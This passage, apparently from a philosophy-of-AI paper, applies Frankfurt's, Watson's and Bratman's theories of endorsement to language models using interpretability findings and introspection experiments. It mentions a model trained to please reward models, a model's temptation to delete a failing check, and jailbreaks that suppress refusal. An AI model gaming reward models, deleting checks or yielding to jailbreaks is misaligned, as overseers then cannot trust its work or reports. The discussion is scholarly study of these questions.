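Structural theories, which try to explain what endorsement adds, hold that whether an agent owns its values depends on how its attitudes are organised now, not on how it acquired them. On these theories, a model could still own a goal that it acquired through training.

Harry Frankfurt's version dates from a 1971 essay that Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. Frankfurt describes two drug addicts who always give in. Both may want to take the drug and also want to refrain. One addict wants to act on the desire to refrain. This is a second-order volition, a desire about which of one's desires should lead to action. The other addict doesn't care which desire he acts on, and Frankfurt calls such an agent a wanton. A wanton can deliberate skilfully about how to get what it wants, so intelligence alone doesn't make an agent's will its own.

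Most of the circuits look wanton in this sense. In the bleach and ammonia graph, the refusal features inhibit the warning features and the model refuses, but nothing in the graph represents the two tendencies or a preference between them. Reflection training comes closer to producing such a representation, because one of the passages that Haiku 4.5 learned to write discusses the temptation to delete a failing check, and calling an inclination a temptation represents it as one not to act on. The lens does not show whether the model's silent representations keep this structure. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" could reflect a simple preference for honest reports, with no view about which inclination to act on.

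In his own essay in the collection, Gary Watson argues that second-order desires lack the authority Frankfurt gives them, because they are only more desires, and an agent might be a wanton about those too. Frankfurt answers that a person can identify decisively with a desire, which leaves no further question to ask at higher levels. Watson finds this arbitrary unless something other than the desire's level gives that desire authority.

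For Watson, that authority comes from valuing. A mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby desires something that she doesn't value at all. A person's values combine with factual beliefs to produce judgements about the best thing to do, all things considered. People act freely to the extent that these judgements control what moves them to act. The judgements are about courses of action, so the agent doesn't have to represent its own desires. That makes Watson's theory easier for a language model to satisfy than Frankfurt's.

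The closest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and that jailbreaks can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Although this resembles a person who sees that something is wrong and does it anyway, recognising that a request could cause harm is a factual judgement, which a model could make without valuing the prevention of harm. To test whether a model has such values, researchers could vary both the benefits and the dangers of a request, and look for a representation that tracks the balance between them and controls whether the model helps.

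Watson also describes attitudes that resemble values but aren't. A strict upbringing may make someone feel guilty about divorcing and call divorce wicked, even though they judge that there is no good reason to stay married. Haiku's heavily trained apology could be an acculturated aversion of this sort. The ethical words in the workspace don't rule that out, since people often express such aversions in evaluative language too.

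In Michael Bratman's theory, a person endorses a desire by having a policy of treating it as a reason when deciding what to do, provided that the policy guides their decisions and does not conflict with their other policies. Someone who feels a desire for revenge, for instance, might have a policy of giving it no weight. Such policies also connect what a person does at different times, which Bratman considers part of governing oneself.

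A gate is a natural mechanism for a policy of this kind, because it determines how much one representation counts in later computation. Of the six cases, the model that pleases reward models comes nearest to having such a policy. Its bias features are active in every dialogue tested, and they help to make a reward model's supposed liking for something count in favour of it, in poems as well as in answers about law schools. However, the features increase the influence of a fact about reward models, not of one of the model's own desires. There is also no evidence that the model can compare this policy with others and give it up. Its weights carry the same tendency into every conversation, but one would expect a habit to be stable in that way too.

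In the introduction to the collection, Watson suggests that the indoctrinated citizens of *Brave New World* might have effective second-order volitions, and he concedes that this problem affects his own account as much as the other theories of this type. A model that satisfied one of these theories after researchers had planted its values would raise the same problem.

### Whether models represent their own states

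Frankfurt's and Bratman's theories both require an agent to represent its own desires. Some of the best evidence that language models represent any of their own states comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, in which researchers injected concepts into a model's activity and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Across 500 concepts, Google's Gemma3-27B answered yes in about 39 percent of trials with an injection and in none of the trials without one. Its base model answered yes about 40 percent of the time in both conditions, so it was not detecting the injections.

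The ability therefore comes from later training, although that training was not designed to produce it. In another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, training the model to imitate good responses was not enough, and the ability appeared with direct preference optimisation.

Gemma's default "No" comes from gate features, which an injection suppresses. When the researchers reset about 200 of these features to their no-injection levels during injection trials, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they copied the levels seen during injections into trials without one, the model reported an injected thought in up to 25 percent of them. The prompt was the same throughout, so the reports depended on the model's internal state. The false reports show that they depended on the gate features, whether or not a thought had been injected.

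The most important gate also responds to something very general. It is most active when no concept has been injected, and pushing the model's activity strongly in either direction along many different concepts makes it less active. Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers. When the researchers began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, the model named the right concept 57.7 percent of the time, and resetting the gates lowered this only to 46.2 percent. A model can thus detect that something is unusual without identifying it. Endorsing a desire requires both identifying it and treating it as one's own, and this circuit does not combine the two.

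The study also gives a reason not to rely on asking models whether they endorse their values. With a weaker injection, Gemma reported an injected thought in only 10.8 percent of trials. After the researchers removed the direction associated with refusal, this rose to 63.8 percent, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3 percent. They suspect that training models to deny having thoughts or internal states suppressed accurate reports. If so, whether a model claims or denies having a preference about its own goals might reflect what it was trained to say.

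Nothing in these experiments required the model to approve or disapprove of what it detected. Researchers could test for this by injecting an inclination, such as one to flatter the user, instead of a concept, and then asking an ordinary question. A wanton model would flatter, while a model with something like a second-order volition should reduce the inclination's effect on its reply without anyone drawing attention to it. The researchers would then have to show that the model does this by representing the inclination as its own, since a circuit that merely opposes flattery would produce the same reply.
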